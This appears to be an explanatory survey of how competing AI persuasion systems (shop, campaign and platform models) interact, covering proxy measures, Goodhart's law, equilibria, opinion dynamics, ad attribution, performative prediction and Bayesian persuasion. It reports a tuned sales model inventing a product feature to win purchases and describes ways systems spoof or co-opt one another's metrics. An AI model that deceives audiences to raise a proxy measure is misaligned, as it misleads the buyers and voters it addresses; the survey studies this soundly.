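# When several AI systems compete to persuade the same people: success measures, targeting and equilibria

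## The setting: persuaders, audiences and measures of success

Companies, political campaigns and online platforms use AI systems to influence what people buy, believe and watch. Each owner tunes its system to increase a measure such as sales, votes, clicks or viewing time. Several of these systems often try to influence the same people at once, so each system's results depend on what the others do. A *persuader* is any AI system, or the party running it, that tries to change what people believe or do. An *audience* is the people whom several persuaders try to influence at the same time.

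Three AI systems might try to influence the same woman in one day, though their owners have never spoken to each other. In the morning, a shop's model writes her a pitch for a sports watch case that fits the watch she owns, and the shop scores the model on purchases. At lunch, a candidate's model sends her a message about taxes. The campaign scores that model on votes or, because her ballot is secret, on what she tells a pollster. In the evening, a video platform's model picks her clips, and the platform scores it on viewing time.

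El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a similar situation in a simulation. They tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social-media posts from news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different personas, each of whom read two rival messages and picked one. The experiment differs from the woman's day in two ways. It measures social-media success by which post readers prefer rather than by viewing time, and the seller, the candidate and the influencer each compete only within their own trade.

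### What the owner wants, what the owner counts, what the audience needs

| System | What its owner wants | What its owner counts | What is good for the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's model | Lasting profit | Purchases | A case that fits, at a fair price |
| Campaign's model | The seat | Votes, or stated voting intention | An accurate picture of the candidates |
| Platform's model | Viewers who keep coming back | Viewing time | An evening she is glad of afterwards |

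Purchases, votes and viewing time are *proxy measures*, countable quantities that the owner optimises the system for in place of what the owner or the audience really wants. In one of El and Zou's examples, the original description of a watch case didn't mention silicone, but the tuned model's pitch promised soft, flexible silicone. If a shopper buys the case, the purchase count goes up, even though she has bought on false information and the shop may later face a return or a legal complaint.

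A proxy can diverge from both the owner's goal and the audience's good, and correcting the first problem doesn't necessarily correct the second. A shop that subtracts returns and adds repeat custom has a better measure of profit, but the measure still rises when the model sells a customer a case she has no use for. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives every agent its own metric and goal. This is the right start, but the audience's good needs a separate symbol because it may not be any agent's goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that systems aligned with their owners can still conflict when the owners' interests diverge.

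People still need proxies to make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure, as the philosopher Sven Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization*. He works through a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the true value depends on several features, the proxy covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. In this model, fully optimising the proxy reduces every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

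Neth's small example has two features, x and y, which for a sales pitch could be appeal and accuracy. True value is x + y, and the budget constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best pitch has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. A system rewarded only for appeal ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. This is worse than before if the pitch started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but slightly better if it started at (2, 2), with a total of 4. The harm from optimising a proxy such as appeal therefore depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected feature can fall.

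### Goodhart's law and its four variants

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises for it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) separates four mechanisms that the slogan combines. The persuasion examples below are illustrations.

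- *Regressional*: choosing the highest score also chooses the luckiest one. A shop tests a thousand pitches and keeps the one with the most purchases, though part of its lead came from who happened to see it.
- *Extremal*: hard optimisation leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds. People who watch forty minutes a day may like a platform better than people who watch ten, which is no evidence about people who watch six hours.
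- *Causal*: the measure and the goal share a cause, so pushing the measure directly leaves the goal where it was. Voters who like a candidate tend to answer her messages, so a campaign counts replies; its model learns to end every message with a question, and replies go up without any extra votes.
- *Adversarial*: another party with different aims exploits the measure. A platform ranks clips by viewing time, so a shop's model holds back the price until the last second, and the platform records the wait as interest.

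For the regressional case, Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as the goal plus random noise. If true quality and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable across the thousand pitches, a pitch that scored ten sales above average is in expectation only five sales better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to overcome, since Bayes' rule supplies the correction, while Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. Both are right, because the correction gives the shop a realistic forecast but doesn't remove the noise from the measure. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

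A standard example of the causal variant comes from language model training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that long answers tend to be good because informative answers are often long. A scoring model may then reward length, and optimising against it produces longer answers of the same quality. Adversarial failures, unlike the others, require a second party. Manheim's multi-agent paper divides multi-party cases into five types, from accidental steering to outright hacking of another system's goal.

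In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, with long tails favouring the strong law. This matters for persuasion if a few messages, such as an invented scandal, can draw enormous numbers of clicks for reasons unrelated to their value, because a system searching for clicks will tend to find those messages.

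### Best responses and equilibria

So far, only one persuader has optimised each measure. When several compete, it is useful to ask which actions they settle on. A persuader's *best response* is the action that serves it best, given what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of actions, one for each persuader, in which no persuader can gain by changing only its own action.

Suppose two campaigns, A and B, compete for 100 voters, and each can describe its record plainly or exaggerate it. Each cell gives A's votes and then B's (the numbers are invented).

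| | B plain | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| A plain | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A exaggerates | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |

If B stays plain, A gets 60 votes by exaggerating and 50 by staying plain. If B exaggerates, A gets 50 votes by exaggerating and 40 by staying plain. Exaggerating is therefore A's best response either way, and the same holds for B, so the only equilibrium has both exaggerating. The vote is then 50–50, as it would be if both stayed plain, so the campaigns have lost nothing by their own measure. But voters have heard two inflated records, which the table doesn't take into account.

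This is a *pure* equilibrium, in which each side settles on one action. Some contests have no pure equilibrium. Suppose A chooses to talk about either prices or crime while B, without seeing A's choice, prepares a rebuttal on one of the two topics. Each cell now gives A's votes, and B gets the rest.

| | B rebuts on prices | B rebuts on crime |
|---|---|---|
| A talks about prices | 45 | 60 |
| A talks about crime | 55 | 45 |

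Whatever pair of actions they start from, one side can gain by switching. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, allowed *mixed* strategies, in which players choose among their actions at random with set probabilities, and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions then has an equilibrium. In the equilibrium here, A talks about prices, potentially its strongest topic, only 40% of the time because B prepares for prices 60% of the time. Against B's mix, A expects 51 votes from either topic, and against A's mix, B does equally well with either rebuttal, so neither can gain by changing its strategy.

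Training may not reach an equilibrium, where persuaders would stop changing their strategies. El and Zou trained models on an audience's choices between drafts, then had them compete against fixed opponents, including the untuned version of themselves. This shows which way a measure of success pushes one persuader, but not where two persuaders would end up if each kept retraining against the other.

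### Two kinds of audience

The vote counts in those tables were based on an assumed audience reaction. That reaction depends on how people revise their beliefs. *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks* (2023) names two broad ways to model this, Bayesian and non-Bayesian.

A rational, or Bayesian, audience knows what each persuader stands to gain and discounts its claims accordingly. Suppose the woman thinks the watch case has a 50% chance of being good. If the shop's model praises every good case and 80% of the bad ones, its praise should raise her estimate only to about 56%. If the model praises every case, her estimate should stay at 50%. Work on *Bayesian persuasion*, where a persuader commits to a rule for revealing information, assumes this kind of audience. The assumption is demanding because the woman has to know how often the model praises bad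 cases.

An averaging audience does something much simpler. Under the DeGroot rule each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions she hears, her own usually included:

new opinion of person i = w_i1·x_1 + w_i2·x_2 + … + w_in·x_n

Here x_j is person j's current opinion, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives it. Each person's weights are never negative and add up to one. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces the rule back to the social psychologist French, who wanted to measure social power, or how much one person's starting opinion counts in the group's final one. In a chain of three people who weight themselves and their neighbours equally, the middle person's starting opinion makes up 3/7 of the final opinion and each end person's makes up 2/7.

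Their example with two immovable sources is closer to competing persuaders. The sources are at 0 and 1, and a listener starts at 0.9, giving equal weight to each source and to her own current opinion. Her opinion moves to 0.63, then 0.54, and eventually settles at 0.5, as it would from any starting point. If the upper source exaggerates and claims 2, she settles at 1 instead. A rational listener who expected the exaggeration would have subtracted it, but the averaging rule has no step for doing so.

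Two changes to the averaging model make the audience harder to sway. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the listener always gives some fixed weight to her starting opinion. If that is half the total weight, she settles at 0.74 instead of 0.5. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) sets out this model in the same notation as DeGroot's. In bounded-confidence models, people ignore views too far from their own, so a listener at 0.9 who disregards anything more than 0.5 away ignores the source at 0 and drifts to 1.

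With the same sources and starting opinion, the listener ended up with three different opinions. A theorem about competing persuaders therefore depends a good deal on the rule it assumes for how listeners change their opinions. A narrow confidence bound also splits whole populations into separate clusters of opinion, as *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) prefers the Friedkin–Johnsen model partly because it is mathematically manageable, and uses a version in which some people are more easily persuaded than others. In 2017, Proskurnikov and Tempo observed that researchers had rigorously analysed only a few of these models and had given even less attention to testing them in experiments.

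### Separate literatures, three views

The findings on competing persuaders come from fields that seldom use the same measure. Information economics measures how much a rational audience learns. Work on influence games over networks tracks average opinion or the number of people who adopt a position. Research on recommender systems mostly counts *engagement*, meaning recorded reactions to content such as clicks, shares and viewing time. Simulations with language models often report a measure like El and Zou's *excess win rate*, the number of percentage points above 50 by which an audience prefers one model's messages to another's. Even within opinion dynamics, Shirzadi and colleagues find that physicists and computer scientists build parallel models of the same process in different vocabularies. Because results can't be converted from one field's measure to another's, comparisons across fields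 more often concern mechanisms and directions of effect than sizes.

There are three views in this work about what competition between persuaders does. On the first, competition informs the audience, because some rival has a reason to reveal whatever a persuader would like to hide. On the second, competition rewards whatever the persuaders' owners measure, so persuaders get better at producing purchases, votes or viewing time whether or not the audience benefits. On the third, opposing efforts largely cancel out, so opinion ends up about where it would have been without them, and everyone is worse off for the exaggeration and the effort.

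## How one system's measure is disturbed by another's actions

When several AI systems try to persuade the same audience, each owner's measure of success depends partly on what the other systems do. For example, a shop whose sales rise by 10% will usually credit its own model, but the rise could also have come from a rival that stopped advertising that week, or from a platform that began showing the shop's messages to people more likely to buy. An owner who keeps tuning a system on sales is therefore tuning it partly on its rivals' behaviour.

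Manheim defines the resulting failures from the persuader's side. A multi-agent failure occurs when other agents' actions lead an agent that could have done well to harm its own results, whether or not any of them meant harm. Under this definition, two campaigns that both gain by misleading the same voter haven't failed. His five types describe how persuaders spoil one another's measures and don't cover what the audience loses.

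### Interference that nobody intended

*Accidental steering* happens when several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them didn't anticipate, and this causes one of the single-agent Goodhart failures. In one of Manheim's models, each agent i controls a quantity x_i, which is also its measure. Its real goal is worth a + Σx when the total Σx is at or below a threshold T, and a − Σx when the total is above T.

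In an invented example, x_i is the number of messages a shop sends a customer each week, a is 10, and the customer ignores all the messages if she gets more than 7 in total. Two shops send 3 each, so the total is 6 and the goal is worth 16. When a third shop also starts sending 3, the total rises to 9 and the goal is worth only 1 for all three shops. Each shop's own measure is still 3. No shop can see the others' messages, so a shop can't tell from its own records what went wrong.

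*Coordination failure* is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. Two health charities might both want people vaccinated against flu, while their systems bid for the same advertising slots. If each has £100 and slots are allocated in proportion to bids, bidding £10 each gives them half the slots and leaves each with £90 for clinics. A system scored on its share of the slots can raise its score by bidding £40 while the other still bids £10, which wins it 80% of them. If the other system also bids £40, each gets half again but has only £60 left. Manheim models resource contention this way and notes that the waste occurs even when the agents' goals are identical.

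One system's shortcut can also give another system false data. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when three restaurant-booking systems make phantom bookings to secure more seats for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, pricing systems adjust to the apparent demand, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. The booking systems aren't trying to mislead the pricing systems, but their phantom bookings still distort the demand data that the pricing systems use.

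### Deliberate attacks on a rival's measure

The remaining types involve an opponent. In *adversarial misalignment*, the victim has an incomplete model of how others can influence its situation, and the opponent selects the cases that model handles badly. Manheim compares this to chess engines that choose the openings their opponents play worst. Suppose candidate A's system answers whichever criticism draws the most comments, because this has won votes before. B's campaign notices that A's answers on housing put voters off, so it criticises A on housing every day, without falsifying anything or touching A's data. A's comment count stays high while A loses votes.

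*Input spoofing* means putting false evidence into the data that a victim's system learns from. *Filtering* means hiding true evidence so that the rest misleads. False clicks on a shop's advertisement are an example of spoofing. The shop's model counts them as interest and shifts its budget towards people who won't buy. Planted bad reviews put off some buyers directly, and the lost sales then lead the shop's model to drop a pitch that was working. A seller who discourages dissatisfied customers from leaving reviews is filtering. The reviews that remain are all genuine, but a platform that ranks products by rating will place the seller's product too high.

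In *goal co-option*, the opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and uses that control to change the victim's reward, data or output. For example, an intruder could relabel newsletter sign-ups as purchases in a shop's sales records, and the shop's model would learn to collect sign-ups. A platform that sells advertising and also decides what counts as a successful advertisement has the same power without a break-in, because it can change an advertiser's target by changing that definition.

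Manheim's evidence for these attacks comes mostly from outside persuasion. He cites Enron, which legally manipulated electricity prices by exploiting the known rules of an automated market, and allegations that high-frequency traders post orders and quickly cancel them to lure others into trading. He lists false reviews as an example of spoofing and thinks social-network bots are probably using similar strategies, but he gives no figures for how often such attacks happen or how well they work. In the published paper he calls his list of five types "conceptually complete". He was less confident in an earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, where he wanted the types to be exhaustive and non-overlapping but wasn't sure they were either.

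An attack and an accident can look alike to the system's owner. If a shop gets clicks without sales, the cause might be a hostile rival or a popular video that sent curious visitors. The difference matters for the owner's response, because the shop only has to filter out the curious visitors once, but a rival can watch what the filter removes and change its method. A system can also *satisfice*, which means accepting a good-enough option instead of searching for the highest score. Manheim expects this to help against accidental over-optimisation but not against an agent that sets out to exploit the system.

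### Who gets credit for a sale

Interference matters even when every click is real and no one is hostile, because owners have to decide which system caused a sale, a problem called *attribution*. Suppose the shop's email model (A) and a platform's advertising model (B) advertise the same watch case to the same 1,000 people.

| Systems running | Buyers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60 |
| A only | 80 |
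| B only | 80 |
| Both | 90 |

With both systems running, the shop makes 90 sales. If it splits the credit evenly, each system gets 45. But switching off only one system, whether A or B, reduces sales by just 10, to 80, so each system's credit is four and a half times the sales it adds. If each system instead counts every buyer it messaged as its own sale, the two reports add up to 180 sales, twice the real number.

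Switching off either system alone loses 10 sales, but switching off both loses 30 rather than 20, because each partly replaces the other. Whichever system comes first adds 20 sales, and the second adds 10. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each system 15, which adds up to 30. But a shop deciding whether to keep paying for A while B is running should use the figure of 10.

The problem gets worse when the owners train their systems on credited sales. Of the 90 buyers, 60 would have bought without a message, and a system can get credit for those sales just by messaging the buyers first. Suppose each system can message only 100 people. In a group of 100 regular customers, 50 will buy anyway and messaging them adds 2 more sales, so the system is credited with 52. In a second group of 100, only 2 will buy anyway but messaging them adds 8 more, so the system is credited with 10.

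Competition doesn't correct this. If B is already messaging the regulars and a second message adds nothing, A can message them too and get half the credit, 26 sales, or message the second group and get credit for 10. The best response for each system is to message the regulars when the other does. Together they then add 2 sales, when they could have added 10 by taking one group each. Both owners see a high proportion of buyers among the people they paid to reach.

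### Why a controlled test changes with the competition

The usual remedy is a controlled test, in which the shop withholds A's messages from a random half of the audience and compares purchases between the halves. This removes the 60 people who would have bought anyway, since they appear equally in both halves, but it doesn't remove B's influence on the result.

When B is silent, 80 of every 1,000 people who receive A's messages buy, compared with 60 of every 1,000 who don't, so A's effect is 20 sales. When B is running, the figures are 90 and 80, so A's effect halves to 10 although its messages are the same. If a sale is worth £1 and messaging 1,000 people costs £15, A is worth running in the first case and loses money in the second. A shop that tested A while B was silent would wrongly keep running it after B came back.

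If B's owner is running its own test and also withholds B's messages from a random half of people, A's test mixes people who heard from B with people who didn't, and measures an effect of 15. This is a correct average for that week, but it is wrong for a week in which B messages everybody or nobody.

*Parallel Experimentation and Competitive Interference on Online Advertising Platforms* (Waisman, Sahni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on JD.com, a large online retailer that also sells advertising. The experiment was designed to measure each advertiser's effect with and without its competitors' advertisements. It showed that an advertiser who ignores competitors' actions can misjudge the effect of its own advertising by a factor of two or more. The watch-case shop makes an error of this size if it measures an effect of 20 while B is silent and still relies on that figure once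 B is running and the effect is 10.

The JD.com experiment is good evidence that competitors change each other's test results, because it ran on a working platform. But it covers only one retailer, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere.

A platform can also disturb a test when no rival is involved. Schwartz (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, gives the example of a landscaping company that compares an advertisement about sustainability with one about beautiful gardens. The platform's targeting system may show the first to people who like outdoor activities and the second to people who like home decor. If 6% of the outdoor group and 4% of the decor group would respond whichever advertisement they saw, the sustainability advertisement will have a 50% higher response rate because of its audience, even though the two messages are equally persuasive.

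### Retraining on data that every system has altered

A misleading test can affect more than one decision because most owners retrain their systems repeatedly. The disturbance gets into the next version of the model, and that version's messages alter the data that every owner later trains on. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the data on which their owners later retrain them. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends it to several competing systems. One of its examples is a set of navigation apps, each of which forecasts travel times from traffic that all the apps' recommendations have helped to create.

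The central idea is a *performatively stable* equilibrium, in which each owner that retrains on the data the current models jointly produce gets back the model it already has. The owners may still be missing better options, because retraining treats the data as fixed and ignores how a different model would have changed them.

A small example shows how rivals affect this process. Each system i sets the intensity of its campaign, x_i, equal to the demand it measured in the previous round. Demand depends on both campaigns:

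demand for i = 1 + 0.3·x_i + c·x_j

The coefficient c is the effect of the rival's campaign. It is positive here because advertising for one watch case makes people think about watch cases in general. A system with no rival settles where x = 1 + 0.3x, at about 1.43. Suppose two such systems, each settled at 1.43, start to share an audience. The numbers are again invented.

| Round | Intensity of each, c = 0.4 | Intensity of each, c = 0.8 |
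|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 3.83 |
| 3 | 2.68 | 5.21 |
| 10 | 3.28 | 19.64 |

With c = 0.4, each extra unit of intensity on both sides raises next round's demand by 0.7, so the increases shrink and both systems settle at 3.33. With c = 0.8, each extra unit raises it by 1.1, and the campaigns grow without limit. Either system alone would settle at 1.43, so an engineer who tested one by itself would have no warning of this growth. A budget would eventually stop it, but at a level chosen by whoever set the budget.

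The outcome also depends on the sign of c. If c is −0.8, each campaign takes demand from the other. Both could in principle stay at 0.67, but any difference between them grows by 10% a round until one has stopped campaigning and the other is back at 1.43. A tiny early lead, perhaps from a lucky week, determines which one stops.

Narang and colleagues prove when retraining is sure to settle. They compute a number ρ from how far each system's data shift when the models change (γ_i), how strongly such a shift alters the direction in which retraining pushes the model (β_i), and how sharply losses rise away from the best model (α):

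ρ = √(Σ (β_i·γ_i / α)²)

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. In the example, β_i and α are both 1 and γ_i is √(0.3² + c²), so ρ is 0.71 when c = 0.4 and 1.21 when c = 0.8. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since at c = 0.65 ρ is just over 1 and the two systems still settle, at an intensity of 20.

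Every additional system adds a term to the sum, so the condition gets harder to meet, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. In the example, with a mild c of 0.2 between every pair, four systems settle at 10 but five diverge, even if the fifth is identical to the others.

### Stable is not the same as best

At a Nash equilibrium, no system can gain by changing only its own model, even when the effect of that change on the data is counted, while a performatively stable equilibrium rules out only gains made with the data fixed. Narang and colleagues split the slope of a system's loss into P_i, the effect of changing the model while the data stay fixed, and Q_i, the effect that comes through the change in the data. If the losses are smooth and no system is at a limit on its choices, P_i + Q_i = 0 at a Nash equilibrium and P_i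 = 0 at a performatively stable one.

In the example, suppose each owner earns 1 for every unit of demand and loses half the square of the gap between intensity and demand, because both overspending and unmet demand are costly. If demand is treated as fixed, the best intensity equals demand, which is the retraining rule. With c = 0.4, both systems settle at 3.33 and each owner earns 3.33. If only one owner raised its system's intensity to 3.95, it would create extra demand for itself and earn about 3.43. Retraining doesn't lead to this increase, because last round's data don't show what would have happened at 3.95. If both owners accounted for their own influence on demand, they would reach the Nash equilibrium at 4.76.

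Narang and colleagues compared the two kinds of equilibrium using data on Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. In their simulated market, two platforms set prices across eleven locations, and each platform's demand depended on both platforms' prices. Combined revenue was modestly closer to its maximum at the Nash equilibrium than at the performatively stable one. The base demand came from real rides, but the researchers assumed the response to prices, using a rule of thumb that a 50% price rise cuts demand by 75%. The simulation therefore can't show how real riders respond to two competing systems. Its "social" optimum also counts only the two platforms' costs and leaves out passengers, just as the table of exaggerating campaigns left out voters.

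Sometimes no single stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example that fits a campaign deciding where to send canvassers. Suppose the campaign visits a street only when its model predicts a turnout of half or less, and everyone votes if visited but nobody votes otherwise. If the model predicts 0, canvassers visit, everyone votes, and the retrained model predicts 1. The canvassers then stay away, nobody votes, and the next model predicts 0 again, so retraining on the latest data keeps alternating between 0 and 1. Real responses are less extreme, but they can still change abruptly. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of public schools in Wisconsin, where graduation rates jump at the cutoff that decides which students get extra help.

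If the campaign retrains on all past rounds instead of only the latest one, its predictions run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and approach 0.5. An algorithm has *no regret* if its average loss over time comes down to that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove more generally that when every competing system uses such an algorithm and losses are bounded, the full collection of past models is performatively stable, regardless of how many systems there are or how strongly they affect one another.

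This guarantee applies only when one past round is drawn at random and all the systems use their models from that round. Rival persuaders normally deploy their newest models and have no reason to coordinate such a draw, so the models actually in use could keep changing. Farina and Perdomo also note that in the worst cases a stable solution gives the highest possible loss, so stability doesn't imply a good result.

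The clearest runaway loop in a deployed system comes from pricing. Manheim recounts how two sellers' simple pricing programs on Amazon, each responding to the other, pushed the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If one program always charges 1.3 times its rival's price and the other charges 0.99 times (again invented figures), every round multiplies the price by about 1.29. Either rule would give a stable price if the rival's price were fixed. Trivedi and colleagues also cite the Flash Crash, in which interactions between automated trading systems destabilised the stock market. They also mention pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, although the study they cite, by Calvano and colleagues, used a simulated market.

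Trivedi and colleagues argue that more capable systems will make such interactions worse, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to adapt, and the sooner the pattern disappears. This is plausible for persuasion, where a pitch that works is easy to copy or rebut. But their paper states a position rather than a measurement, and neither the Amazon programs nor the trading systems were trying to persuade anyone. The JD.com experiment did involve persuaders competing for one audience, but it measured how their advertisements interacted during a test, not what happened when the advertisers retrained on the results.

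## The view that competition makes persuaders informative

Law and politics often rely on rivals to expose what the other side would hide. Gentzkow and Kamenica's talk *Competition in persuasion* gives adversarial courts, rules on media ownership and First Amendment law as examples. The two economists also developed much of the theory behind this view, starting with a model of one persuader and a rational audience.

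### One prosecutor and a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor and the judge both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full result.

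Out of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone, and if it reveals everything, she convicts 30. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 innocent ones. It then points to guilt for 60 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she puts each of these defendants' chance of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts all 60.

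The judge reasons correctly. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average to the starting 30%, and they do, because she puts the chance of guilt at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%. But the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She is right in 70 of 100 cases (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* how much a user can gain from a single AI system with this kind of interest. In their model, the user guesses a string of yes-or-no facts, and the system's goal is to get her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the facts are independent, its advice doesn't improve her expected score. If they are related, she can gain, because the system can't always hide one fact without revealing another. They prove that her expected score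 is never more than 1.5 times what she would get alone, and they construct a case with six facts where it is 39/31 (about 1.26) times what she would get alone.

### Adding a defence lawyer

Suppose a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal can run any test the prosecutor can, including further tests on cases the prosecutor has already reported. Neither lawyer can remove evidence the other has shown. The prosecutor starts with their best investigation, and the two lawyers then reply to each other as follows.

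1. The prosecutor's report leaves 60 defendants at exactly 50%, and the judge convicts all of them.
2. The defence runs a test that identifies one of the 30 guilty defendants. The judge convicts that one, but only 29 of the remaining 59 are guilty, which puts each of them just below 50%. She acquits them, so convictions fall to 1.
3. The prosecutor clears one innocent defendant among the 59. Now 29 of the remaining 58 are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, and convictions rise to 59.
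4. The defence identifies another guilty defendant, which brings convictions down to 2. The prosecutor clears another innocent one, which brings them back up to 58.

The totals after the prosecutor's replies fall from 60 to 59 to 58, and the totals after the defence's replies rise from 1 to 2 to 3, until they meet at 30. By then the judge knows who is guilty. The defence lawyer helps prove guilt because both lawyers choose their tests before they know whom the tests will incriminate, and the defence benefits from the effect on everyone else.

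The same reasoning rules out every outcome short of full disclosure. If a report leaves the chance of guilt at 50% or more but below 100%, the judge convicts, and the defence can gain by revealing the truth because some of those defendants are innocent. If a report leaves the chance above zero but below 50%, she acquits, and the prosecutor can gain by revealing the truth because some are guilty. Full disclosure is stable because neither lawyer can hide what the other reveals. The judge then decides all 100 cases correctly.

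This depends on the two lawyers wanting opposite things. If the second lawyer were another prosecutor, 60 convictions would still be an equilibrium, because neither would want to reveal more information.

Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. Wu and Ye's (2021) experiment, also called *Competition in Persuasion*, found that single persuaders used noisy signals, as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict, and that audiences followed their suggestions. When two competing persuaders revealed information publicly, one after the other, they revealed more in total than a single persuader did.

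### When an added persuader reduces information

Outside the courtroom, competition doesn't always have this effect. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that whether competition can reduce information depends on one condition. Each persuader must be able to bring about, on its own, any feasible outcome that tells the audience more, whatever the others reveal. If this condition holds, the persuaders never reveal less in equilibrium than they would if they acted together, whatever their preferences. If it fails, they will reveal less for some preferences.

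Competition does not always make persuaders informative. Suppose a shopper will buy a watch case only if she knows it fits her watch. The shop's AI system has access to the size of the case, the watchmaker's has access to the size of the watch, and both companies profit if she buys. A single company with both sizes would publish them. With two companies, it is an equilibrium for both to stay silent, because neither size is useful without the other and so neither company gains by publishing alone.

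The condition does hold in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2017), where Gentzkow and Kamenica let each persuader choose any signal, including one that depends on the others' signals. The defence lawyer needed this freedom to run further tests on exactly the 60 defendants whose guilt the prosecutor's report had left in doubt. The paper's results also cover only pure strategies.

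Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that adding a persuader can also make the audience worse off when revealing verifiable information is costly. Each persuader may reveal less because the others are revealing more.

A simple example in which each seller can leave the persuading to the other has the same result. Suppose a watch case has a 50% chance of having passed a waterproof test, and a customer will buy it only if she thinks it probably passed. The maker earns £10 if she buys, and showing her the result costs £4. If only the maker can show her the result, it always shows her a pass, so she can take silence to mean a fail. Now suppose the shop also earns £10 from a sale and can show her the result for £4. In one equilibrium, each shows her a pass only 60% of the time, because showing it earns £6 for certain, and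 leaving it to the other earns £10 with a 60% chance, an average of £6. If the case passed, there is then a 16% chance that neither shows her the result and she doesn't buy a case she would have wanted.

### Several misaligned AI systems

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to conversations with AI systems. A user has to choose an action a, and the best choice depends on a state of the world y that she can't observe. Each of k systems has information about y and its own preferences over her action. The providers first fix how their systems will respond in any conversation. The user learns these rules, talks to the systems and then acts.

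The user's utility u measures, from 0 to 1, how good each action is for her in each state, and U_i does the same for system i. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the systems' utilities comes close to the user's:

|w_1·U_1(a, y) + … + w_k·U_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε, for every action a and state y

The weights w_i are never negative and add up to one, c is any constant, and ε is the largest remaining error. No single system's goals have to match the user's, and nobody has to know the weights. Collina and colleagues derive three guarantees from this assumption, and each holds in every Nash equilibrium among the providers.

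| What the user does | What else must be true | What she is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to every system and responds in the best possible way | A perfectly aligned system could teach her which action is best | What a perfectly aligned system would give her, minus 2ε |
| Reports her beliefs honestly and usually picks the action that looks best | Her information and the systems' information are substitutes, so each adds less once she has the other | The most she could get with everyone's information, minus 2ε, an estimation error and a cost for imperfect choices |
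| Evaluates every system, then uses only the best one | Nothing more | What a perfectly aligned system would give her, minus 2ε |

The proof of the first guarantee is short. Any provider could switch its system to the rule a perfectly aligned system would use, and the user would then make the same decisions whichever provider had switched. In equilibrium no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise either. That average is within ε of the user's utility both before and after the switch, so her equilibrium utility is at most 2ε below what she would get after it.

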